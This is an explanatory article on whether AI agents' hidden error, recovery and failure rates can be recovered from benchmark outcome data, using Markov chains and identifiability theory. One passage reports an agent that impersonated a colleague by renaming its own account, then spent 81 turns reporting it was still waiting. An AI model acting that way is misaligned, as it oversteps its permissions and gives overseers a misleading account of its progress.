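# Identifiability of Hidden Error and Recovery Rates from AI Agent Outcome Data

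## The hidden error-recovery chain and what identifiability means

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, such as calling a tool or editing a file, and reads the result of each step before choosing the next. On a long task it may make a mistake and later correct it, or make one that causes the whole attempt to fail. Most large benchmarks score only whether the task succeeded, as Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*. These scores do not directly show how often the agent errs, how often it repairs an error, or how often an error is fatal. Such a rate is identifiable from a given kind of record if enough of those records could reveal it. If a rate is not identifiable, collecting more data of the same kind will not help.

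Suppose one agent slips on 1 step in 100 and never repairs a slip, while another slips on 1 step in 5 but immediately repairs 95% of its slips. The chance that a step does lasting damage is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for the first agent and 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 for the second. They therefore complete tasks of every length equally often, and no amount of pass/fail data can distinguish them. The difference matters in tasks where slips can't be undone, such as sending payments, because the second agent then does lasting damage on 1 step in 5, while the first still does so on only 1 in 100.

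Anyone who read the logs would quickly see the difference between the two agents. In a successful run of 69 steps, the agent that never repairs its errors has made none, while the self-repairing agent has made and repaired about 13. The hard question is how much an evaluator can work out without reading the logs, or after reading only part of them.

### The baseline without repair

A run is one attempt at a task, and a step is one action the agent takes within it. In the simplest model, a run has N necessary steps, each correct with probability p independently of the others, and the agent makes no repairs. The run succeeds only if every step is correct, so its chance of success is p^N. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use this model as their baseline and note that at p = 0.99 the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps. (0.99^68 is about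 0.505 and 0.99^69 about 0.4998.) At p = 0.999 it falls below one half at 693 steps, so cutting the error rate tenfold allows runs roughly ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Both agents from the opening example fit this curve exactly if "correct" means "leaves no lasting damage". Under that definition, 1 − p can be much lower than the actual error rate. For the self-repairing agent, 1 − p is 0.01, and the actual error rate is twenty times higher.

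Another weakness of the baseline is that steps in real runs do not look independent. Wang and colleagues cite figures for SWE-agent, a coding agent, using GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. They interpret this cautiously, since the errors were not assigned at random and a hard task could cause both the first failure and the next. Still, the drop is a reason to want a model in which earlier steps in a run affect later ones.

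### The three-state chain

A Markov chain is a system that, at each step, moves between states or stays put with probabilities that depend only on its present state. An absorbing state is one that the chain never leaves. Wang and colleagues describe a run as a Markov chain with three states. In the clean state, the run is on track. In the error state, which they call "contaminated", the run carries an error that the agent has not repaired. The failed state is absorbing, so a run that enters it cannot recover.

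Every run starts clean. The error rate q is the chance per step of moving from clean to error, the recovery rate r the chance of moving from error back to clean, and the failure rate b the chance of moving from error to failed. With the values q = 0.03, r = 0.25 and b = 0.05, the transition matrix, which gives the chance of each move from the state on the left to the state at the top, is:

| From | to clean | to error | to failed |
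|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 1 − q = 0.97 | q = 0.03 | 0 |
| error | r = 0.25 | 1 − r − b = 0.70 | b = 0.05 |
| failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Wang and colleagues chose these rates for illustration and did not estimate them from any agent. The chain assumes that a clean run must enter the error state before it can fail, so it cannot fail in a single step. The chain also assumes that the chance of repair is the same on the tenth step after an error as on the first, which probably overstates how often an agent stuck in a loop recovers.

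A five-step run starts clean and stays clean on step 1 (probability 0.97). On step 2 the agent misreads a file, which moves the run to the error state (0.03). On step 3 the agent continues with the wrong belief (0.70). On step 4 it rereads the file and corrects itself (0.25), and on step 5 the run stays clean (0.97). The product of these probabilities is about 0.0049, so roughly one run in 200 takes exactly this path. If the agent had instead overwritten the only copy of the file on step 4, the factor 0.25 would become 0.05 and the run would stay in the failed state from then on.

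The probability that a run contains no errors is 0.97^5, or about 0.859. Applying the matrix five times to a clean start sums over all possible paths and gives 0.911 for clean, 0.078 for error and 0.011 for failed. The gap between 0.911 and 0.859 comes from runs like the one above, in which the agent made an error and recovered. These are nearly 6% of the runs that finish clean, and they get the same pass mark as the error-free runs.

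The rates also determine the repair probability, which is the chance that an error is eventually repaired. The agent may repair the error on the next step (0.25), or stay in error once and then repair it (0.70 × 0.25), and so on. These probabilities sum to 0.25 / (1 − 0.70), which is r/(r + b), or five sixths. The repair probability differs from the recovery rate r, which measures how quickly repairs happen.

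Recovery makes a large difference to long runs. With q and b as above, Wang and colleagues compute that raising r from 0 to 0.25 increases the chance that a run has not failed by step 100 from about 0.1 to about 0.6.

### What an evaluator can record

The states are hidden, so an evaluator cannot directly observe that the agent has entered the error state when, for example, it misreads a file. The evaluator has to rely on some of the following instead.

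- The final outcome, pass or fail. Even this needs a decision about the chain. A grader who inspects the finished work and rejects any leftover mistake is asking whether the run ended clean, and the share of such runs after N executed steps is the clean-finish curve. A grader who only notices runs that have broken down is measuring the survival curve, the share that have not failed. After five steps the two stand at 0.911 and 0.989.
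- The length of the task, meaning the work that it requires. Wang and colleagues separate this "required" horizon from the "realized" one, because repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty operations.
- The number of steps that the agent actually executed. This is easy to log and easy to misread, since a run can go on long after it is lost. In one trajectory that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated software company needed to ask a colleague a question. It renamed its own account to that colleague's name, sent the question to someone else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting.
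- Labels on individual steps, from a person or another model who reads the log.

Step labels come closest to showing the states, but annotators do not all label the same thing. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, count a step as an error when it is a decision that changes the state of the task, is wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and takes the task off every path that could still solve it. They count a run as recovering if it eventually solves the task, whether or not its next steps were correct. The resulting recovery rate combines the repair of the first mistake with everything that happens afterwards, so it cannot be used as r. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, mark three moments in failed runs of coding agents: the decisive error, the point after which no recovery follows, and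 the first visible sign of trouble. The first two marks are about as close as any labels come to showing when a run enters the error state and then the failed state. Because they annotate only failed runs, the marks do not cover errors that agents repaired on the way to success.

Some researchers fit Markov chains directly to agent logs, but the states in these chains are visible behaviour. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a record consists of the observed steps of a run followed by success or failure, and software groups the steps into states such as "plan", "tool call" and "retry". An agent that is planning could be in the clean state or working from a false belief, and the paper includes the caveat that its fitted chain is not meant to recover every hidden state of the agent.

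### Identifiability

In the opening example, which is the simplest case of the problem, each step has a chance s of a slip, and each slip has a chance u of going unrepaired. A run of N steps succeeds with probability (1 − su)^N. With unlimited pass/fail results at every length, an evaluator could estimate the product su to any precision, but not s or u separately. For example, s = 0.01, u = 1 and s = 0.2, u = 0.05 give the same chance of success at every N.

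Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, developed the general theory of identifiability for statistical models with finitely many parameters. According to the study notes titled *Rothenberg (1971)*, he calls two parameter values observationally equivalent if they imply the same probability distribution for the data. A value is identifiable if no other value is observationally equivalent to it. The identified set contains all the values that share one distribution. For the two agents, it is the curve su = 0.01, running from s = 0.01, u = 1 to s = 1, u = 0.01. This set is informative even though it is not a single point, because it rules out any slip rate below 0.01.

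A year earlier, Bellman and Åström (1970), in *On Structural Identifiability*, had asked a version of the same question about physical and biological systems. They wanted to know how much measurements of inputs and outputs can show about internal structure, and which experiments would determine the internal couplings uniquely. Jacquez and Greif (1985) later argued that identifiability is a property of a model together with particular experiments. Whether r is identifiable therefore depends on the data, such as survival curves or step labels, as well as on the three-state chain and its clean start. The known start is part of the information. Alsammani (2026), in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, notes that known initial conditions often restore identifiability to models that lack it.

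Data can identify a function of a model's parameters without identifying any of the parameters individually. Here the data identify the product su but neither s nor u. Alsammani defines a function of the parameters as identifiable when any two parameter values that produce the same output also give the function the same value. Knowing su is enough to predict success on longer tasks of the same kind, but predicting what happens when repairs become impossible requires s.

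**Exact identification and identification up to names.** Suppose a further measurement showed that s and u sum to 0.25. Since their product is 0.01, one must be 0.2 and the other 0.05, but the evaluator can't tell which is the slip rate. Alsammani describes such parameters as recoverable only "up to a finite ambiguity". Models with hidden states are prone to this ambiguity because exchanging the names of two states may leave the fit unchanged, which statisticians call label switching. Rothenberg calls a value locally identifiable if no other value in some neighbourhood of it is observationally equivalent, and globally identifiable if no other value anywhere is. The pair (0.2, 0.05) is therefore locally but not globally identifiable.

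Rothenberg also showed that, under weak regularity conditions, a parameter vector is locally identifiable exactly when the information matrix is nonsingular. That matrix measures how sharply the probability of the data responds to small changes in the parameters. For one pass/fail result on a run of N steps, the derivatives of (1 − su)^N with respect to s and u are proportional to u and s, with the same factor in front. Up to a common factor, the matrix therefore has u² and s² on its diagonal and us in the other two places, so its determinant is u²s² − (us)² = 0. Changing N only rescales the matrix, so combining results from runs of different lengths still gives a singular matrix.

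Everything so far concerns structural identifiability, which depends on the model and on what the evaluator measures. Practical identifiability depends on the data collected. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) calls a combination of model and data practically identifiable if the confidence intervals of all the estimated parameters are finite. According to the paper, a practically non-identifiable parameter becomes identifiable with enough further measurements of the same quantities.

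If an evaluator labels every slip and every repair, s and u are both structurally identifiable because the evaluator can count these events. But if the agent slips on average once in a million steps, 1,000 runs of 69 steps will contain no slip about 93% of the time, in which case the evaluator learns nothing about u. More runs would solve this problem, but no number of runs would help an evaluator who sees only whether each run passed.

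A computer will usually return an estimate whether or not the rates are identifiable. Noorain and colleagues ran into this problem when they gave language models chains of up to eight linked tool calls and scored each call against a fixed reference answer. The tools computed their outputs with constants that the models never saw, so after one wrong value a model could not derive the reference value for the next step. None of the 580 steps that followed an error matched the reference. They observe that, under this scoring, a model that corrects itself 20% of the time produces the same data as one that never does.

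They fitted a three-state model with recovery to these data anyway. One of its parameters measures how much an earlier error harms later steps, and the scoring rule had already fixed it at exactly 1. The fit gave estimates of 0.92 and 0.73, with both 89% intervals below 1. The standard checks on the fitting algorithm found no problem because they test whether the algorithm has explored the range of plausible parameter values, not whether the data have narrowed that range.

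## What a success-versus-length curve determines

A success-versus-length curve gives the share of runs that succeed at each task length. Length can mean required work or executed steps, and success can mean surviving or ending clean. An agent with fixed q, r and b has a different curve under each combination of these definitions, and some of the curves give more information about the rates than others. The derivations here assume unlimited runs at every length, so the evaluator knows each point exactly.

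### Length as required work

Suppose that a task consists of N units, such as N records to enter, and that the agent continues until it has finished them all or failed for good. In the clean state, each step finishes a unit with probability 1 − q. Otherwise the agent makes an error, which it must repair before trying the unit again. It eventually succeeds with the repair probability ρ = r/(r + b).

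Let p be the chance that an agent in the clean state finishes the next unit. It can finish the unit at once, or it can err, repair the error and be back where it started, with the same chance p as before. So

p = (1 − q) + qρp, which gives p = (1 − q)/(1 − qρ).

In the running example, qρ = 0.03 × 5/6 = 0.025, so p = 0.97/0.975 ≈ 0.9949. Every unit starts from the clean state regardless of what happened in the previous one, so the chance of finishing all N units is exactly p^N. This agent's half-life, the N at which that chance falls to one half, is about 135 units.

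The curve p^N has only one parameter, p. The success rate at one length is enough to calculate p, and success rates at other lengths only test whether the model is right. An evaluator who knows p therefore has one equation for three unknown rates, q, r and b. The odds of finishing a unit rather than failing on it are p/(1 − p) = (1 − q)(r + b)/(qb), which comes to 194 in the example. An agent that errs on about 0.5% of its steps and never repairs an error has the same odds, although the agent in the example errs nearly six times as often. The odds depend on r and b only through their ratio, so the curve does not determine the speed of repair. If both rates doubled, the agent would spend less time in the error state but succeed exactly as often.

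If repairing an error also finished the unit, as it did for the two agents in the opening example, p would be 1 − q(1 − ρ) = 0.995 and the half-life about 138 units, but the curve would still determine only one number. With a limit on the number of steps, however, a slow repair could use up the available steps, so success would depend on r and b separately.

### Ord's half-life

The best-known curves of this kind are in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. It fits a curve to each agent's results on over a hundred software tasks. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it would succeed half the time. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) stresses that the horizon measures the serial human labour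 an agent can replace, not how long the agent can work alone. The curve is therefore work-indexed, provided that an hour of human work always contains about the same number of units. The task lengths are also partly uncertain. When METR (2026) announced version 1.1 of the task suite, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that in METR's data an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Survival analysis, the statistics of time to failure, calls the chance of failing next, given no failure so far, the hazard. If the hazard is constant, the success rate falls exponentially with task length, so the 50% horizon is a half-life and determines all the other horizons. An agent that succeeds on 80%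 of tasks of some length should succeed on 0.8³, or 51%, of tasks three times as long, so its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon (more precisely, ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32). Its 99% horizon should be about 1/70 of its 50% horizon. METR's estimates of the 80% and 50% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise.

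Ord judged that the exponential fitted roughly as well as the log-logistic curve that METR used, with one free parameter instead of two, and he left a formal test to later work. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, which agrees with the derivation above. He also took it to suggest that current agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, but this doesn't follow, because recovery changes the curve's half-life and not its shape. The agent in the running example repairs five errors in six and has an exactly exponential curve with a half-life of 135 units. If it repaired none, the curve would still be exponential, with a half-life of 23 units.

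The same goes for Ord's remarks about people. The humans in METR's data succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a constant hazard predicts far less than that. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures. In this chain, better correction would give people a longer half-life, but their curve would still be exponential. He also suggested that the curve pools people of different ability, and a mixture of exponentials declines more slowly than any single one.

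Ord has since changed his mind about the constant hazard. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) accepts a reanalysis of METR's data based on the Weibull distribution, which generalises the exponential by adding a parameter k. The hazard is constant if k = 1 and falls with length if k is smaller. Every agent's k was significantly below 1, with most near 0.6, and the human value was about 0.37. With k = 0.6, an agent that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks would succeed on 35% of two-hour tasks, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better still, and the two curves give estimates of the 99% horizon that differ by a factor of 20. Even the middle of the curve depends somewhat on the fitting. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent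 models by up to 20%.

If the hazard really falls, some assumption behind p^N fails for these tasks. Some tasks may be harder per minute than others, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote to his first essay, or the rates may improve as a run goes on. In either case, the second parameter, k, does not help separate q from r and b. Any constant values of these rates give a constant hazard, so k must reflect something else.

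### The choice of unit

A curve can look exponential or not depending on the units of its horizontal axis. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, sorted into four groups by human completion time, from at most 5 minutes to at least two hours. From the shortest group to the longest, the average success rates on a single attempt were 76.3%, 59.8%, 50.5% and 52.1%. Under one chain, success cannot rise with the amount of work, so human time was probably a poor measure of the work these agents had to do. According to the paper, document-processing tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same duration need 15 to 25. From the shortest group to the longest, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks.

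Khanal and colleagues also conclude that reliability falls faster than exponentially, but this conclusion too depends on the unit of task length. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. The paper treats long tasks as four times as long, so exponential decline would give 0.758⁴ = 33% success on them, but the observed rate was 22.2%. By the paper's own definitions, however, short tasks take a person at most 5 minutes and long ones at least 30, so long tasks are at least six times as long in human time. Exponential decline would then give at most 19% success, so the observed decline is slower than exponential. Ord's correction shifts the result in the same direction.

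A controlled task avoids this problem. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on tasks of set length. In one family of tasks, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of nodes and could find the next node only by inspecting the current one. The number of hops is the required work, so this is close to the work-indexed case. If success is p^N, doubling the number of hops should square the success rate. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs at 8 hops, so it should have succeeded in about 76% at 16, but it succeeded in only 13%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, where squaring predicts 45%. The published rates are all close to multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs, and a few of them rise with length. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain a fall from 87% to 13%. More likely, the error rate rose or repair got worse on the longer tasks, and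 the three-state chain with constant rates leaves out both.

### Length as executed steps

Now let N be the number of steps that the agent has executed, and count a run as a success if it has not failed. Let S_N be the share of runs that survive N steps, and x_N the share that are in the error state at that point. On the next step, a fraction b of the runs in error fail. Meanwhile the error state gains a fraction q of the clean runs, of which there are S_N − x_N, and keeps a fraction 1 − r − b of its own:

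- S_{N+1} = S_N − b·x_N
- x_{N+1} = q(S_N − x_N) + (1 − r − b)·x_N = q·S_N + (1 − σ)·x_N, where σ = q + r + b

Multiplying the line for x by b, and writing y_N = b·x_N for the share of runs that will fail on the next step, gives

- S_{N+1} = S_N − y_N
- y_{N+1} = qb·S_N + (1 − σ)·y_N

All runs start clean, so S_0 = 1 and y_0 = 0. The survival curve then depends on the rates only through the sum σ = q + r + b and the product qb, so agents with the same σ and qb have the same survival curve.

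The curve also determines qb and σ. No run fails on step 1. The share that fails on step 2 is qb, and the share that fails on step 3 is qb(2 − σ). In the example these shares are 0.0015 and 0.002505. The second is 1.67 times the first, so σ = 0.33. The evaluator now has two equations for three rates, one more than the work-indexed curve gave, and still can't solve for any of them. Exchanging q and b, for instance, changes neither the sum σ nor the product qb. An agent that errs on 5% of its clean steps, with a 3% chance per step that an open error becomes fatal, therefore has the same survival curve as the agent in the example. If no run ever fails, the curve is flat at 1 and shows only that q or b is zero.

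Most of the information about σ is in the first few steps. The hazard is zero on step 1, climbs over the next ten steps or so and then stays near 0.46%. After that, the survival curve is almost indistinguishable from 1.014 × 0.9954^N, which halves about every 150 steps. An evaluator who tests only long runs could easily mistake the curve for a pure exponential and estimate one parameter instead of two.

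None of the measurements described so far is a survival curve, because METR, Khanal and colleagues, and Mittal all score the finished result. To draw a survival curve, an evaluator would need to determine whether each run was already beyond repair after N steps, which takes more than checking its output.

### Runs that must end clean

Suppose instead that the evaluator stops the agent after N steps and passes only runs with no remaining errors. For short tasks, we can list every path that ends in the clean state. Let C_N be the total probability of these paths.

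- C_1 = 1 − q, because the agent must not err.
- C_2 = (1 − q)² + qr. Either the agent makes no error, or it errs on step 1 and repairs the error on step 2.
- C_3 = (1 − q)³ + 2(1 − q)qr + q(1 − r − b)r. The middle term covers an error that the agent repairs on the very next step, with one clean step before or after. The last term covers an error that stays open for one step before the repair.

With the example rates, the pass rates for one-, two- and three-step tasks are 0.97, 0.9484 and 0.932473. An evaluator could recover q, r and b from these figures alone. One-step tasks give q = 1 − 0.97 = 0.03. In two-step tasks, the share of runs with a repaired error is 0.9484 − 0.97² = 0.0075, and dividing this by q gives r = 0.25. For three-step tasks, subtracting the first two terms from 0.932473 leaves 0.00525. Dividing this by qr = 0.0075 gives 1 − r − b = 0.70, so b = 0.05.

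The clean-finish curve therefore identifies all three rates, provided that q and r are both above zero. If q is zero, no errors occur, so r and b have no effect on the curve. If r is zero, a run with any error cannot pass, whether or not the error becomes fatal, so C_N = (1 − q)^N for any b. Even when r is positive, b has little effect on the pass rate for short tasks. Raising b from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers the three-step pass rate by less than 0.0004, so estimating b accurately from such tasks would take a great many runs.

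The hazard on this curve falls from 3% on the first step to about 0.46% in the long run, because new errors lower the success rate immediately while repairs take time to catch up. One chain with constant rates can therefore produce a constant, rising or falling hazard, depending on what the evaluator counts. An agent that keeps working without noticing its mistakes and is then graded on the final result would show a falling hazard. This probably doesn't fully explain Ord's Weibull result, because at these rates most of the fall happens within about ten steps, whereas a Weibull hazard with k = 0.6 keeps falling at every length.

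Mittal's other three families of task come close to the clean-finish case. The model receives a fixed number of operations, from 2 to 32, one per turn, such as updates to account balances or edits to a string. A program then compares the final answer with the correct one. Across all four families, an exponential curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. If a clean-finish curve is exponential from the first step, r is close to zero and the curve gives only q. A near-zero r agrees with Mittal's observation that agents rarely recovered from errors. But the comparison did not include a curve with recovery, so it cannot rule out a modest r.

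Mittal also found that the average accuracy of individual steps in long runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third, and interpreted this as a rising hazard. A constant q could produce the same fall. If agents seldom repair their errors, more runs carry an error as time goes on, and later steps in those runs are wrong too. Showing that the hazard rises would require measuring how often runs that have no errors so far make their first one. The paper's extrapolations also need caution, because it projects a success rate of 0.42 on eight-step tasks from an average per-step reliability of 0.61, but 0.61⁸ is about 0.02.

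### Graders that miss errors

So far the grader has always noticed a leftover error. Real graders are less thorough, since a test suite, for example, can pass a program that still has a bug in it. Let g be the chance that the grader passes a run that ended clean, and h the chance that it passes a run that ended in error. The algebra is simplest if b = 0, so that no error is ever fatal and a run is always in one of two states. The share of runs in error then follows x_{N+1} = q(1 − x_N) + (1 − r)·x_N. Starting from zero, this gives

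x_N = q·(1 − (1 − s)^N)/s, where s = q + r.

The pass rate is g for clean runs and lower by g − h for the others, so overall it is

P_N = g − (g − h)·x_N = g − q(g − h)·(1 − (1 − s)^N)/s.

The four unknowns q, r, g and h affect the curve only through three numbers: the sum q + r, the pass rate g of clean runs, and the product q(g − h). Suppose the grader passes every clean run and 20% of the runs that end in error. With q = 0.03 and r = 0.25, the sum is 0.28 and the product is 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.024. An agent with q = 0.06 and r = 0.22 has the same sum, and if its grader passes every clean run and 60% of erroneous runs, the product is also the same, 0.06 × 0.4 = 0.024. In both cases 97.6% of one-step runs pass, and the pass rate levels off at 91.4% on long tasks. The two curves are identical at every length, so the curve alone can't be used to tell whether an agent errs less often or has a more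 lenient grader.

An evaluator can measure h by giving the grader work with known errors, after which the curve determines q and then r. Without such a test, the curve still gives a lower bound on q. Because g − h can't be larger than g, which is 1 here, q must be at least 0.024.

### Any number of hidden states

Eliminating y from the two survival equations gives a rule that links any three successive points:

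S_{N+2} = (2 − σ)·S_{N+1} − (1 − σ + qb)·S_N

The clean-finish curve follows the same rule from a different starting point. In the example, 1.67 × 0.9484 − 0.6715 × 0.97 = 0.9325, which is again the three-step pass rate.

A rule of this kind, called a linear recurrence, holds for any number of hidden states. Suppose that a run which has not failed can be in any of n states, that each state has its own pass rate, and that failed runs never pass. Each step multiplies the probabilities of the n states by the same n × n matrix. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, the nth power of such a matrix is a fixed weighted sum of its lower powers. The pass rates inherit the same weights:

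P_{N+n} = a₁·P_{N+n−1} + a₂·P_{N+n−2} + … + a_n·P_N

The n weights and the first n pass rates determine every later point, so at most 2n numbers specify the whole curve. Testing longer tasks does not raise this limit.

As states are added, the number of unknowns grows much faster than the number of values the curve can fix. A general chain of this type has n² transition probabilities among the n states, n pass rates and n − 1 starting probabilities. Two states give 7 unknowns, and the curve fixes at most 4 numbers. Five states give 34 unknowns, and the curve fixes at most 10. The three-state chain has fewer unknowns because it starts clean and can't go straight from clean to failed. With an imperfect grader and b above zero, it has five unknowns, q, r, b, g and h, but the curve fixes only four numbers: q + r + b, qb, g and q(g − h).

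This also explains why the survival curve determines so much less than the clean-finish curve. For survival, g = h = 1 because the grader treats clean runs and runs in error alike, so q(g − h) is zero and q can't be separated from b. For the clean-finish curve, g = 1 and h = 0, so q(g − h) is q. Once the evaluator knows q, the product qb gives b, and the sum gives r.

The limit also applies to R(d), the "reliability decay curve" in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*. This curve shares its name with that of Khanal and colleagues, but it measures the probability that a run has succeeded by step d. Despite its name, R(d) never falls, because a larger step budget never undoes a success. For a task that requires N units of work, it would rise towards p^N, the work-indexed success rate. The shape of the rise depends on how many steps successful runs take, which cannot be determined from pass/fail results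 without a step count.

The chains in that paper have two absorbing states, success and failure, and one chain also has six working states. Each working state has eight possible moves whose probabilities sum to 1, so seven are free, which makes 42 free probabilities in all. The chance of succeeding on exactly step d obeys a six-term recurrence, so at most 12 numbers determine the whole R(d) curve. This doesn't invalidate the paper's estimates, which come from counting visible transitions, but it limits what a matching curve can confirm. Predicted and measured R(d) differed by at most 0.053 on held-out runs from seven simulated frameworks, but a chain with quite different transitions could have passed the same check.

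One of the paper's simulations generated 15 sets of runs in which the next state depended on the last two states, then fitted chains in which the next state depended only on the last one. A test based on the sequence of states rejected all 15 of these wrong models, while a test based on how long successful runs took rejected none.

The table gives the numbers that an exact curve fixes in each case, and the rates that follow from them.

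| Case | Numbers the curve fixes | Rates recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Work-indexed curve | One: (1 − q)(r + b)/(qb), or equivalently p | None |
| Survival curve | Two: q + r + b and qb | None |
| Clean-finish curve | Three: q, r and b | All, if q and r are above zero; only q if r = 0 |
| Imperfect grader, b = 0 | Three: q + r, g and q(g − h) | None, unless the evaluator knows h; then q and r |
| Imperfect grader, b above zero | Four: q + r + b, qb, g and q(g − h) | None, unless the evaluator knows h; then all three |
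| Any chain with n hidden states besides failure | At most 2n | Depends on which moves the chain allows |

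## The trade-off between error frequency and recovery

The survival curve in the running example fixes q + r + b at 0.33 and qb at 0.0015. Choosing q then determines the other two rates, b = 0.0015/q and r = 0.33 − q − b. One agent can err much more often than another and still have the same survival curve if each of its errors is less likely to become fatal.

### The identified set

The recovery rate r can't be negative, so the error rate q must lie between the two values where r is zero. There q + 0.0015/q = 0.33, or q² − 0.33q + 0.0015 = 0, which gives 0.0046 and 0.3254. The failure rate b has the same range, since q and b are interchangeable. The recovery rate is highest, at 0.2525, when q and b both equal √0.0015 ≈ 0.0387. So the agent repairs an open error on at most about one step in four, and possibly never.

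The lower limit on the error rate q equals the hazard late in a run, about 0.46% per step. Every failure requires a separate error, so in the long run errors can't be rarer than failures.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls a parameter partially identified when the data and assumptions confine it to a set smaller than its logical range but larger than a single point. Here the logical range of q is 0 to 1, and the curve rules out about two thirds of it. Manski writes that for most of the twentieth century researchers treated parameters as either identified or not, although a few had worked out bounds for particular problems. One was the epidemiologist Peterson (1976), who studied competing risks, the part of survival analysis that deals with several possible causes of death.

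The separate ranges make the identified set look larger than it is, because the rates depend on each other. If q is 0.03, for example, r must be 0.25 and b must be 0.05. The table shows this agent, A, and two others from the set. Agent B errs five times as often as A, but its errors rarely become fatal. Agent C almost never errs and never repairs an error.

| Agent | q | r | b | Surviving 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
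|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.968 | 0.805 | 0.639 | 0.403 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.968 | 0.805 | 0.639 | 0.403 |
| C | 0.0046 | 0 | 0.3254 | 0.968 | 0.805 | 0.639 | 0.403 |

The three agents' logs would look very different. Each of agent A's errors has a one-in-six chance of being fatal, so A makes six errors on average before it fails. Agent B makes 18, and agent C fails on its first error. Among the runs that survive 100 steps, 9% of A's, 46% of B's and 1.4% of C's have an open error at that point. A grader who rejected the runs with an open error would pass 58% of all A's runs, 34% of B's and 63% of C's.

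### The same trade-off in units of work

A work-indexed curve allows an even wider trade-off because it fixes only the odds of finishing a unit, (1 − q)(r + b)/(qb) = 194. An agent that errs on 0.51% of its steps and never repairs an error has the same odds as one that errs on 15% of its steps and repairs 97% of its errors, since 0.85/(0.15 × 0.0292) is also 194. An agent that errs on half its steps also fits the curve if it repairs 99.5% of its errors. The curve therefore gives a lower bound of 0.0051 on q but no useful upper bound.

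Agents A, B and C have different work-indexed curves, with half-lives of 135, 71 and 150 units. B survives as many steps as the others but finishes fewer units before it fails, because it spends many of those steps carrying or repairing errors.

An evaluator who had both curves for the same agent could work out all three rates. The survival curve gives qb = 0.0015 and r + b = 0.33 − q. Putting these into the odds gives (1 − q)(0.33 − q) = 194 × 0.0015 = 0.291, and the only solution below 1 is q = 0.03. Manski calls the general principle an intersection bound. If several sets must all contain the true value, so must their overlap. In his example, data from three clinicians put the same survival probability in the intervals 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. The overlap is 0.5 to 0.6, and the narrowest interval does not affect it. Similarly, each curve alone leaves a wide range for every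 rate, but only one combination of rates fits both. The method requires the same constant rates to govern both curves, and a survival curve is hard to measure.

### Forecasts that need no rates

For some purposes, it doesn't matter which agent is behind the curve. If nothing about the agent or the tasks changes, A, B and C will survive equally often at every length, including lengths that nobody has tested. The mean time to failure is also the same. A cycle consists of a clean stretch, which lasts 1/q steps on average, and an open error, which lasts 1/(r + b). For agent A this is 33.3 + 3.3 = 36.7 steps, and A goes through six cycles on average, so it fails after 220 steps. B goes through 18 cycles of 12.2 steps, and C through a single cycle of 220. In general, the mean time is

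(1/q + 1/(r + b)) × (r + b)/b = (q + r + b)/(qb) = 0.33/0.0015 = 220.

Economists have long distinguished this kind of forecast from predictions about a change. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, credits the clearest statement of the distinction to Jacob Marschak, who wrote in 1953 about forecasting the effects of taxes. Past outcomes are enough to forecast the effects of a policy that has been in place before, which Heckman compares to looking up a table. Predicting the effects of an untried policy requires the structural parameters, the quantities that describe how buyers and sellers behave. In the chain, the structural parameters are q, r and b.

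### What happens when something changes

A developer might reduce q with better instructions, raise r with more frequent checking, or reduce b by adding a confirmation step before irreversible actions. The table gives the mean number of steps to failure after each change, assuming the other two rates stay the same.

| Agent | No change | r doubled | q halved | q cut by a third | b halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
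| A | 220 | 387 | 420 | 320 | 407 |
| B | 220 | 333 | 340 | 280 | 433 |
| C | 220 | 220 | 437 | 328 | 223 |

Three agents with the same curve respond quite differently to the same parameter changes. Doubling r does not help C, because C has no recovery. Halving b helps B more than any other change in the table.

The evaluator can still settle some comparisons from the curve. Halving q is better than doubling r for every agent in the identified set, though one change may be harder to make than the other. The margin is exactly 1/q steps, which is 33 for A, 7 for B and 217 for C, so the evaluator knows which change is better but not by how much. The evaluator can't tell from the curve whether cutting q by a third is better than doubling r, because it is worse for A and B but better for C.

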